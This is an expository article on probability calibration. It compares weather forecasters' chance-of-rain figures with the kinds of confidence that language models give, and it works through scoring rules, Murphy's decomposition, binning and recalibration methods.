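# Calibration in forecasters and in language models

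## Forecasts, language models and the numbers each gives

A person or system that gives probabilities is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the things it calls 70% likely happen. Meteorologists can check their calibration by comparing their forecasts with the weather that follows. Researchers now apply the same standard to language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, because people ask these programs factual questions and need to know how far to trust the answers.

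A weather service may forecast a 70% chance of rain tomorrow afternoon, and a language model asked when somebody was born may give a date and add "70% sure". The forecast is about a future event that a gauge will record, and it can be compared with earlier 70% forecasts. The date of birth is already fixed, so the model's 70% can only be right about how often answers given with that number are correct. Researchers can also get several other numbers from a language model that could equally be called "confidence", most of which never appear in the reply.

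### The event behind a chance of rain

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The event must be defined precisely. For example, the American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *probability of precipitation (POP)* defines the event as at least 0.01 inch of rain (or the equivalent in melted snow) at a specific point over a specific period. The term dates from 1966, when the US Weather Bureau, now the National Weather Service, began issuing such forecasts nationwide.

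Even experts interpreted the probability of precipitation differently. Schaefer and Livingston (1988), in *What Does the "Probability of Precipitation" Mean?*, quote a mathematician who in 1968 listed four plausible readings: rain somewhere in the area, rain over all of it, the fraction of the area that gets wet, or more than a trace of rain at one particular spot. He found no consensus in a small sample of atmospheric scientists, and colleagues versed in probability often told him the number meant "nothing". The Weather Service's manual applies the probability to any given point in the forecast area and describes the figure as "meaningless" without a clear time period.

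The arithmetic is short. Put $N$ rain gauges in the area and let $R_i$ be 1 if gauge $i$ records measurable rain and 0 otherwise. The probability at that gauge is $p_i = \Pr(R_i = 1)$, and the published figure is the average

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i .$$

Three points with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 50% average to a forecast of 30%. This $P$ is also the share of the area that the forecaster expects to get wet. That is consistent with the National Weather Service's *Precipitation Probability*, which warns that a 40% chance does not mean rain over 40% of the area. The 40% is an average over many afternoons, and on any one of them the whole county may stay dry or get soaked. Schaefer and Livingston therefore test a season's forecasts by checking the average share of the area that got wet, which would be 20% across all the 20% forecasts if the forecasting was perfect.

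One dry day doesn't show that a 70% forecast of rain was wrong, because a single day can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. The same applies when a language model gives a birth date with 70% confidence. The event is then that the answer is correct. A person can look up the date and record 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong, but testing the 70% figure requires a large set of answers given with the same confidence.

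### How a language model produces text

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It works in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the program computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, write it as

$$p(\mathbf{w}) = \prod_{t} p(w_t \mid \mathbf{w}_{<t}),$$

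where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\mathbf{w}_{<t}$ is everything before it. To write a reply, the program draws one token from the distribution, appends it, computes the next distribution and draws again.

A language model chooses each token by a random draw, so the same question can get different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

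The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers inside the model, and training sets them. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the program goes through an enormous collection of text and predicts each token from the ones before. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) the quantity to maximise appears as

$$\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The log loss is a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The loss depends on the text, whether or not the text is true. If a web page gives the wrong birth date, a model that put most of its probability on the true date receives a high loss. Researchers disagree about whether such training can still produce probabilities that track the truth.

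Pretraining produces a base model, which Kalai and colleagues describe as an approximation to the distribution of its training text. A base model continues the text it is given, so people get answers from it by writing the prompt as a quiz with the last answer missing, often with a few solved examples first.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with imitation. They collect instructions paired with good replies and continue training with the same log loss, so that the model approximates the distribution of helpful replies instead of text at large. They may then collect people's judgements of the model's replies, train a second model to predict those judgements as a score, and adjust the language model towards replies that score well. For mathematics and other questions with a checkable answer, a program can compare the reply with the known solution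 and give the reward directly. Both kinds of reward training aim for a high average reward. Wagner and Abend point out that each reward applies to a single reply, not a distribution, so the model would maximize its reward by putting all its probability on the best reply. For example, if a model is rewarded only for correctly predicting a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, its best policy is to predict heads every time, and its replies no longer reflect the 60% probability. In practice, developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model.

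Few developers publish their whole training process, but the Allen Institute for AI does. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, followed by a shorter stage on long documents. They then trained the models on example replies, tuned them on pairs of better and worse replies, and used reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Training the larger model took about 56 days, including nine for post-training. The 100 billion extra tokens deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, so experiments that compare base models with assistants may be using base models that have already seen plenty of question-and-answer text. Developers call these models "base" because they have not yet trained them as assistants or rewarded their replies.

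### Four numbers called confidence

**Token probability** is the number that comes most directly from the model's computation. In a multiple-choice test, where the whole answer is one letter, the probability of that letter is a natural forecast that the answer is right. Open questions are harder because the probability is split among different wordings of the same answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence.

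The probability a model gives an answer also depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) scored answers that five open models had given to four sets of questions, using the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities so that long answers were not penalized for their length. The average score was 0.149 when the answers followed the bare question, and 0.732 when the same answers followed the prompt under which the model had originally written them. The ranking of answers changed too, as the chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one rose from 0.568, barely better than chance, to 0.757. A token probability is therefore hard to interpret without the preceding text, much as a chance of rain is hard to interpret without a time period.

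Published figures may also have been corrected. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used 1,000 questions with known answers to rescale the model's probabilities before taking any measurements on another 1,000.

**Answer probability** is the total probability of all replies that mean the same thing, however they are worded. Nobody can list all those replies, so Nakkiran and colleagues estimate it by drawing many replies to one question, having another language model reduce each to a short answer, and counting the results. If 70 of 100 replies reduce to "Paris", the answer probability of Paris is about 0.7. The method's weakness is its rule for grouping replies. Wagner and Abend ask where a reply like "probably heads" should go, and there is no obvious answer.

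**Stated confidence** is the confidence level that a user sees in a model's reply. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked models for it with the prompt "Please give your best guess, along with your confidence as a percentage". The model generates this percentage token by token, like the rest of its reply, so it need not equal the token probability or the answer probability. If the reply instead uses a phrase such as "fairly confident", a researcher has to assign it a number. The National Weather Service, by contrast, publishes a table in which "likely" means 60 to 70%.

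The confidence a language model reports can depend heavily on the form of the request. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small models for confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero. The three resulting rankings of the questions hardly agreed. The highest correlation between any two was 0.247, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On the numerical scale, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. Yet in 26.8% of those cases the model passed when given the choice, although answering has a positive expected score when the chance of being right is above two thirds.

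**A probe estimate** comes from inside the model. While the program processes a question it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, its activations. Researchers record them for many questions whose answers they can grade, and fit a simple formula that turns the activations into a probability. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) the formula is

$$p(z = 1 \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b),$$

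where $\mathbf{h}$ holds the activations, $z$ is 1 if the answer is correct, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are what the researchers fit, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. It is tempting to call this the model's real confidence, but a probe estimates whatever its builders trained it to estimate. The experimenters in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) fitted some probes to predict whether the answer was correct and others to predict the confidence the model would state. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether repeated answers would disagree with one another, which is different again.

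One question can show how the four differ. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it replies "Canberra", which we can treat as a single token. In this invented example, the model gives probability 0.30 to the bare reply "Canberra", 0.38 to "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and 0.14 to "It's Canberra". Replies that name Sydney have a total probability of 0.15, and those that name Melbourne have a total of 0.03.

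| Number | How a researcher gets it | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Reads off the probability that the reply begins with "Canberra" | 0.30 |
| Answer probability | Draws many replies and counts those that name Canberra in any wording | 0.82 |
| Stated confidence | Asks for a percentage; the model writes "95%" | 0.95 |
| Probe estimate | Feeds the activations into a probe trained on right and wrong answers | 0.65 |

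The 0.30 and the 0.82 are consistent, because the 0.30 is one part of the 0.82. Canberra is the right answer, so the outcome is 1 whichever number one picks. Testing whether either number is calibrated takes many questions. Each number sorts those questions into different groups, so the same model may be calibrated on one number and not on another. The claim that language models are or are not calibrated therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies which of the four numbers is meant.

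Wei and colleagues asked several OpenAI models the same short factual questions and measured calibration in two ways. One used the confidence percentages the models stated, and the other used the share of the most frequent answer when each question was asked 100 times. Every model they tested was overconfident in its stated percentages. But o1-preview was roughly calibrated when measured by answer frequency, meaning that its most frequent answers were right about as often as the model gave them.

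Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers and the probe on the same questions. Raw stated confidence had almost no relation to the probe, with a correlation of 0.086. Agreement and the probe were moderately correlated, as expected, since the probe was trained to predict that agreement. After they rescaled each number against graded answers, stated confidence had the smallest calibration error, largely because it stayed close to the average accuracy for every question. Agreement had the largest error but was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. All five models are from the Qwen2.5 family, and the largest has 7 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to the far larger systems of 2026.

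## What calibration requires and how it is measured

A forecaster who predicts the average rate for nearly every case, as the Qwen models did after rescaling, can be calibrated but of little use. Calibration is easy to confuse with several other properties of forecasts.

Let $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let $f$ be the forecast. A forecaster is calibrated if

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid f = p) = p$$

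for every probability $p$ that the forecaster uses. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, write the condition as $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)] = f(X)$, where $X$ is the information behind the forecast, such as a weather map or the text of a question. The condition groups occasions by $f(X)$ and not by $X$. Calibration therefore doesn't require the best forecast that the information allows. It only requires that, among all the occasions with the same forecast, the event happens at the stated rate.

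The definition applies to a set of forecasts, so a single forecast of 30% is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. The same forecaster can be calibrated on one set and miscalibrated on another. Suppose it rains on 25 of 50 winter days and on 5 of 50 summer days. A forecaster who says 30% every day is calibrated over the hundred days, but is 20 points too low in winter and 20 points too high in summer. For language models, the set is usually a collection of test questions, and Nakkiran and colleagues stress that their definition depends on which collection is used.

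Some questions never get an outcome, so calibration on them can't be measured directly. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had panels of language models estimate risks such as the chance that an attacker develops malware successfully with an AI system's help. Because nobody can observe the true values of these risks, they tested calibration by asking the panels how often various AI agents succeed on three published sets of security tasks. Across five models, the expected calibration errors were between 1.6 and 4.5 percentage points, but each set had only 20 to 30 success rates to predict. Lorenz and Fritz treat good calibration on this test as necessary for trusting the risk estimates. It can't be sufficient, because none of the questions they tested was about malware risks.

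### Three forecasters and a hundred days

It rains on 30 of 100 days. Forecaster A gives a 30% chance of rain every morning. B says 10% on 60 of the days, and it rains on six of those. B says 60% on the other 40, and it rains on 24 of those. C says 0% whenever B says 10%, and 90% whenever B says 60%.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Days | Wet days | Share wet | Forecast minus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
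| A | 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0 |
| B | 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% | 0 |
| B | 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 |
| C | 0% | 60 | 6 | 10% | −10 points |
| C | 90% | 40 | 24 | 60% | +30 points |

This is a reliability table. A reliability diagram plots the share of wet days against the forecast, and a calibrated forecaster's points lie along the diagonal. Forecaster A has one point on the diagonal and B has two. C has one point slightly above it, at a forecast of 0%, and another far below it, at 90%.

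The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the table to one number. If a forecaster gives the value $P_k$ on $n_k$ of $N$ days, and it rains on a share $o_k$ of those days, then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert P_k - o_k \rvert .$$

For C this is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.30 = 0.18$. It is zero for both A and B, although B's forecasts are more useful to someone planning a picnic.

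Measuring accuracy, or how often a forecaster is right, requires turning each probability into a yes or a no. If anything above 50% counts as a prediction of rain, A never predicts rain and is right on 70 days. B and C make the same yes-or-no predictions and are both right on 78 days. Accuracy therefore can't distinguish the calibrated B from the miscalibrated C.

B is better than A because B's forecasts have resolution. They separate days with a 10% frequency of rain from days with a 60% frequency, while A gives every day the same forecast. C has the same resolution as B, since resolution depends on how a forecaster groups the days, not on the probabilities assigned to the groups.

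Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not on the weather that followed. Forecasts are sharper when they are spread further towards 0 and 1. Measured as the variance of the forecasts, sharpness is 0 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.194 for C. The outcomes don't justify C's extra sharpness over B, even though it makes C's forecasts look the most informative. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, credit a 2007 paper by Gneiting and colleagues with formalizing the link between sharpness and calibration. The principle is that forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated, which rules out C's forecasts and makes B's better than A's.

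### Scores that reward honest forecasts

A forecasting service usually wants a single score that takes account of both calibration and resolution. It also wants a score that its forecasters can't improve by reporting something they don't believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that under many existing schemes a forecaster was tempted into "hedging", because it was easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to analyze the weather. His proposal was to average the squared difference between forecast and outcome:

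$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} (p_t - y_t)^2 .$$

On each of the 30 wet days A's error is 0.7, and on each of the 70 dry days it is 0.3, so A's Brier score is $0.3 \times 0.49 + 0.7 \times 0.09 = 0.21$. The same calculation gives 0.15 for B and 0.192 for C. Lower is better, so the miscalibrated C scores better than the perfectly calibrated A.

Scores in older papers can confuse readers because Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score for a yes-or-no event. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and he calculated that a constant forecast of 30% would score 0.42, twice A's 0.21.

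A proper scoring rule is one on which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability he or she actually holds. To see that the Brier score is proper, suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is $q$ and reports $p$. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest when $p = q$.

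The average of the plain difference $\lvert p - y \rvert$ is not a proper score. Its expected value is $q + p(1 - 2q)$, a straight line in $p$, so the best report is 0 whenever $q$ is below one half and 1 whenever it is above. A could cut its average penalty from 0.42 to 0.30 by saying 0% every day. B would score 0.30, and C's overconfidence would give it a better score of 0.228.

Log loss, the quantity that pretraining minimizes, is also proper. For a yes-or-no event the loss is $-\ln p$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't. The expected loss is $-q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$, and setting its derivative to zero gives $p = q$ again.

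Two proper rules can still rank the same forecasters differently. A's average log loss is 0.611 and B's is 0.464, but C's is infinite because it rained on six of the 60 days to which C gave a 0% chance of rain. Even if C had said 1% on those 60 days, its log loss would be 0.675, worse than A's. C beats A on the Brier score because that score limits the penalty for any single forecast to 1. B ranks first under both rules. Under a proper rule, each forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs, but proper rules need not agree on how to rank forecasters who make different mistakes.

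### Murphy's decomposition

Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score is the sum of three parts. His derivation was long, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a much shorter route. The identity used above to show that the Brier score is proper also leads there quickly. Within the group of days that all received the forecast $P_k$, the average squared error is $(P_k - o_k)^2 + o_k(1 - o_k)$. Averaging over the groups, and writing $\bar{o}$ for the overall share of wet days, gives

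$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

Despite its name, a larger reliability term means worse calibration. It resembles the expected calibration error with the gaps squared, so large gaps count disproportionately. The uncertainty term depends only on how often it rains, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts the same days.

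| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.042 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.192 | 0.18 |

C has a better Brier score than A because resolution lowers C's score by 0.06, while miscalibration raises it by only 0.042. But A has the lower expected calibration error. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used both measures on 70 language-model forecasters in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, and they warn that a lower calibration error does not necessarily mean a lower Brier score.

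Siegert's version of the decomposition expresses each term as a score or a difference between two scores. Uncertainty is the score of A, who always gives the average rate. Resolution is the improvement from A to B, who sorts the days into groups and labels the groups correctly (0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06). Reliability is how much worse C scores than B by using its own labels instead of B's (0.192 − 0.15 = 0.042). The same subtraction works with other scores, and Bröcker proved the general result for all proper scores in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008). He treats it as obvious there that a score applies equally to probabilities from people and from machines.

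Brier scores should not be compared across different sets of questions, because the uncertainty term varies with the questions. Where it rains on 5% of days, someone who says 5% every morning scores 0.0475, far better than B's 0.15, without being able to tell rainy days from dry ones. Researchers therefore often report a skill score, $1 - \mathrm{BS}/[\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})]$, which measures the improvement over always forecasting the base rate. It is 0 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.09 for C.

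### Recalibration

Anyone who has seen C's record can turn C's forecasts into B's by replacing every 0% with 10% and every 90% with 60%. This relabelling is called recalibration. It requires only a record of past forecasts and outcomes, not knowledge of meteorology. Brier recommended recalibration in 1950 for a series of 85 forecasts in which it rained after only about half of those that gave rain a chance of 80% or more.

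The same operation cannot help A, because A has a single group of days and relabeling it won't separate the wetter days from the drier ones. Many researchers therefore consider poor calibration a smaller defect than poor resolution, at least when outcomes are available and the forecaster keeps making the same errors. A correction based on last year's record may fail if the forecaster or the questions change.

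Most methods fit a smooth curve from old probabilities to new ones, because real forecasters use many more than two values. The best-known method for neural networks is temperature scaling, which converts each probability $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, divides by a number $T$ and converts back. A $T$ above 1 pulls every forecast towards 50%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling keeps the ranking of the possible answers, so accuracy can't fall.

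Having only one adjustable number also limits the method. A temperature of about 5.4 turns C's 90% into the correct 60%, but C's 0% stays at 0% at any temperature. If C had said 1%, the same temperature would turn it into 30%, but it rains on only 10% of those days. Platt scaling adds a constant to the rescaled log-odds, so it has two adjustable numbers and could map 1% and 90% exactly to 10% and 60%.

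*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) popularized temperature scaling. It reported that newer networks made fewer classification errors than older ones but were worse calibrated, and that temperature scaling was the simplest remedy and often the most effective. The networks it studied were classifiers that chose from fixed lists of categories. According to Berta and colleagues, later designs have only partly corrected these networks' overconfidence.

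### Noise in small samples

B's calibration error is exactly zero only because the example uses round numbers. If B's probabilities are correct and B forecasts another hundred days, chance alone might produce eight wet days in the first group instead of six, or 21 in the second instead of 24, and the formula would count each deviation as miscalibration. B's measured error over those hundred days would average about 0.04.

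Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence scores had the same spread as those of a real image classifier. They drew 200 predictions at a time and repeated this a million times. The usual calculation, with the predictions sorted into 15 groups, consistently gave large calibration errors, although the true error was zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, because the formula ignores the direction of random deviations, so they can't cancel out.

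The standard error of an observed frequency is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 20 forecasts at 70% it is

$$\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 20} \approx 0.10,$$

or ten percentage points. A calibrated forecaster could easily see 12 or 16 of those 20 events happen, and two standard errors in each direction reach from about 50% to 90%. Reducing the standard error to two points would take 525 forecasts at that one level.

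Groups of this size are common in tests of language models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 20 of the events a probability above 90%, averaging 94.6%, and 14 of them happened. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have less than a one in a thousand chance of missing six or more, so some overconfidence is likely. The amount is much harder to estimate, because the observed rate of 70% has a standard error of ten percentage points. Forecasts about the same election or company also tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the effective sample even smaller.

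### Scoring the wrong event

Nel's results also show what can happen when a model's stated confidence refers to a different event from the one used to score it. The prompt asked each model for a yes-or-no answer and for its confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 had the worst calibration error, 0.395, and gave a confidence above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions.

Those figures seem to express GPT-5.2's confidence in its own answers rather than the probability of "yes". If they were probabilities of "yes", GPT-5.2 should have answered "yes" almost every time and been right about 40% of the time, because only about 40% of the questions resolved "yes". Its answers were right 65.3% of the time, so it must often have answered "no" and attached a high number. The observed frequencies in Nel's reliability table average out to the 40% share of "yes" outcomes, so the scoring compared that number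 with whether the event happened.

A model that correctly answers "no" with 90% confidence is then scored as having given a 90% probability to an event that didn't occur. If GPT-5.2's figures are read as confidence in its answers, they average about 80% while 65% of the answers are correct, so the model is still overconfident, but by about 15 points rather than the 40 that the published error suggests. Checking whether the average confidence was consistent with the answers would have exposed the problem before anyone calculated the calibration error.

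### The choice of bins

B uses only two values, so its forecasts are already grouped. Other forecasters may say 61.3% one day and 61.7% the next, so few values repeat. The usual solution is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins and compare the average forecast in each bin with how often the event happened. Peng and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, and Roelofs and colleagues found that 15 bins was the most common choice.

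Wide bins can hide errors. If a forecaster gives a 61% chance of rain on 20 days, 14 of which are wet, and 69% on another 20, 12 of which are wet, both forecasts are nine points off, in opposite directions. In a bin from 60% to 70%, the average forecast and the share of wet days are both 65%, so the measured error is zero. C's measured error also shrinks if all hundred days go into a single bin. The average forecast is then 36% and 30% of days are wet, so the calibration error falls from 0.18 to 0.06.

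Narrow bins, by contrast, are noisy because each contains few forecasts. In an example from *Calibrate* (2022), the reliability diagram of a classifier trained on breast cancer data changed a great deal when the number of bins went from just eight to ten. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins rises with sample size, and that bins with equal numbers of forecasts give less bias than bins of equal width. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, later derived limits on the bias for both kinds of bin and used them to find a number of bins that minimizes it.

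The way calibration error is estimated can affect which recalibration method is chosen. Roelofs and colleagues tested which of three recalibration methods worked best for each of ten image classifiers. Selecting by the standard binned error gave the same method as selecting by their best estimate of the true error for three of the ten classifiers. When they instead used an estimate that adds bins as long as the observed frequencies rise from each bin to the next, the selections matched for seven.

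Binning also makes Murphy's decomposition inexact. Siegert explains that replacing each forecast with the average of its bin changes the forecasts slightly, so the three terms add up to the Brier score of the averaged forecasts rather than the original ones. The Brier score itself can be computed without bins, which is a good reason to report it alongside any calibration error.

### Estimates without bins

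No method removes the difficulty completely. Chatterjee and Barber state a limit on every method of estimating the squared calibration error of a forecaster whose values fill some interval around a probability $c$. For any such method, there is a pattern of outcomes on which its average estimate is wrong by at least $c(1-c)/2$, however large the sample. At $c = 0.5$ that is 0.125, about three times C's reliability term. The limit exists because, when every forecast is different, each has only one outcome, which isn't enough to determine a frequency. Any estimate therefore depends on the assumption that similar forecasts come true at similar rates, which is usually reasonable but can't be guaranteed.

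Chatterjee and Barber's method makes this assumption directly. It sorts the forecasts by size and multiplies the error $y - p$ of each one by the error of its neighbor. If the forecaster is calibrated, each error is zero on average, and so are the products. If the forecaster is overconfident in some region, neighboring errors there tend to have the same sign, which tends to make the products positive. In expectation, the average product never exceeds the true squared calibration error, but it may fall well short if the miscalibration changes direction very rapidly from one forecast to the next.

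Berta and colleagues measure miscalibration by how much recalibration improves the score. They fit a recalibration curve on part of the data, then compare scores with and without it on the rest. If the score doesn't improve, there was no detectable miscalibration. The method tends to underestimate miscalibration because an imperfect curve recovers only part of the possible improvement.

One study compared methods of estimating calibration error using simulated outcomes, so that the true error was known. It modeled how often each predicted probability came true for 176 real yes-or-no classifiers, then drew new outcomes from that model. Most estimators fitted and evaluated on the same data overestimated the error on 69 to 98% of the draws. The versions that used separate data did so on 13 to 34%. The typical true error was only 0.012, so these results mainly concern classifiers that were already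 well calibrated.

A third approach, smoothed calibration error, replaces bins with a weighted average of the errors of nearby forecasts at each probability, giving the closest forecasts the most weight. The result depends on how quickly the weights fall off, just as a binned estimate depends on bin width. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a version called SmoothECE, which automatically chooses the smoothing width that equals the calibration error it produces. It therefore averages over a wider range when the forecaster is worse calibrated.

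Nakkiran and colleagues measured the calibration of language models with SmoothECE, so their figures aren't directly comparable with calibration errors computed with 10 or 15 bins. Like every measure of calibration alone, SmoothECE is limited because A would do as well on it as B. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that SmoothECE plots made it difficult to choose between two recalibration methods because the plots left out sharpness.

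### Questions with many possible answers

Whether it rains has two possible outcomes, but a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" has many possible answers, and the model gives a probability to each. Full calibration requires that, across all the cases where a forecaster gives the same set of probabilities, each outcome occurs as often as predicted. For example, when a forecaster gives 70% to dry weather, 25% to rain and 5% to snow, it should be dry 70% of the time, rain 25% of the time and snow 5% of the time.

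Testing this is rarely practical. If we round every probability to the nearest 10%, there are 11 possible forecasts for two outcomes, 66 for three and 92,378 for ten, and each would need its own group of cases. Berta and colleagues' method avoids such groups, but on classifiers with 3 to 26 categories it typically recovered only about 70% of the true error, and much less when they squared the gaps.

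Researchers therefore usually check only the top answer. Nakkiran and colleagues treat the probability of the most likely answer as the confidence, then check whether, for example, top answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. In the weather example, a forecaster passes this test if 70 of 100 such days are dry, even if 10 of the others are rainy and 20 are snowy. This test is enough for someone who only wants to know whether to trust the forecast of dry weather, but the forecasts would badly mislead a city deciding how many snowplows to hire.

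Even with only two outcomes, top-answer calibration can hide a consistent bias. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 50 days, 40 of which turn out wet, and a 30% chance on another 50, 20 of which turn out wet. Both forecasts are ten points too low. The top answer is "rain" on the first 50 days, and it is right 80% of the time. On the other 50 it is "dry", and it is right 60% of the time. Together the top answers are right on 70 of the 100 days, which matches the 70% confidence the forecaster had in each of them.

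## How weather forecasters and other predictors become calibrated

Most people who give probabilities are badly calibrated, and weather forecasters are the best-known exception. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982) reviewed the research up to 1980 in *Calibration of probabilities*. In their summary, reprinted by the blog Daily Speculations (2023), they called weather forecasters "quite well calibrated" but said people in general were usually overconfident, especially on harder tasks. When people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, 20 to 50% of the true values fell outside.

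The review mentions some evidence that weather forecasters avoid this mistake too when they give ranges for tomorrow's temperature. It does not establish whether the reason was their training, their experience, their instructions or the kind of quantity they were predicting. Weather forecasters differ from other experts in all these ways at once, so it helps to compare them with predictors who share only some of their advantages.

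### The record of American rain forecasts

*Probability forecasting in meteorology* describes meteorology as unique in having very large sets of closely evaluated probability forecasts. Much of the early work tested forecasters' own judgement. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, ran three experiments in four forecast offices. Forecasters gave temperature ranges, chances of rain at a point and over an area, and chances of rain with the help of guidance forecasts. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from routine forecasts and experiments that forecasters can produce reliable probabilities. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, put the overall skill score of the 1977 paper's rain forecasts at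 about 31%.

A much larger test had less favorable results. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) used 1.4 million National Weather Service forecasts for 734 stations over two years, along with forecasts from two private companies. It classed a forecast value as miscalibrated if the observed frequency of rain fell outside a 99% interval around that value. Most of the Weather Service's values failed. In its warm-season forecasts for the next day, only the 10% and 90% values passed, although the 20% and 30% values came very close.

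With so many forecasts, however, even values that are only slightly wrong fail this test. For 10,000 independent forecasts of 50%, the interval extends only 1.3 points in each direction. Rounding to the nearest 10% caused some of the error. Bickel and colleagues estimate that raising the next-day values between 40% and 80% by five points would improve calibration. The Weather Service's website usually left out chances below 20%, and the researchers counted each missing number as 0%, which makes the forecasts look too low on average.

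Rounding a forecast loses information. CustomWeather, a private company, published its chances of rain to the nearest 1%, and in most cases it rained more often when the forecast was one percentage point higher.

| Skill score | 1 day ahead | 2 days | 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Service, October–March | 0.469 | 0.409 | 0.329 |
| Weather Service, April–September | 0.358 | 0.295 | 0.223 |
| Weather Channel, October–March | 0.420 | 0.369 | 0.269 |
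| Weather Channel, April–September | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.199 |

Skill falls steadily with lead time because the forecasts lose resolution. The penalty for miscalibration hardly changes over these three days and is about a tenth the size of the resolution term. A forecaster who knows less about Thursday than about Tuesday can stay calibrated by keeping Thursday's forecast closer to the average. People in the laboratory studies tended instead to become more overconfident as questions got harder.

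### Doctors and pneumonia

The usual contrast with weather forecasters is a study of physicians at an outpatient clinic, first published in 1981. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009) found that physicians overestimated the chance of pneumonia in the patients they were treating. But they responded sensibly to differences in how much each symptom's presence or absence revealed, and they seemed to use base rates correctly. Their estimates were therefore informative but too high, an error that recalibration can fix.

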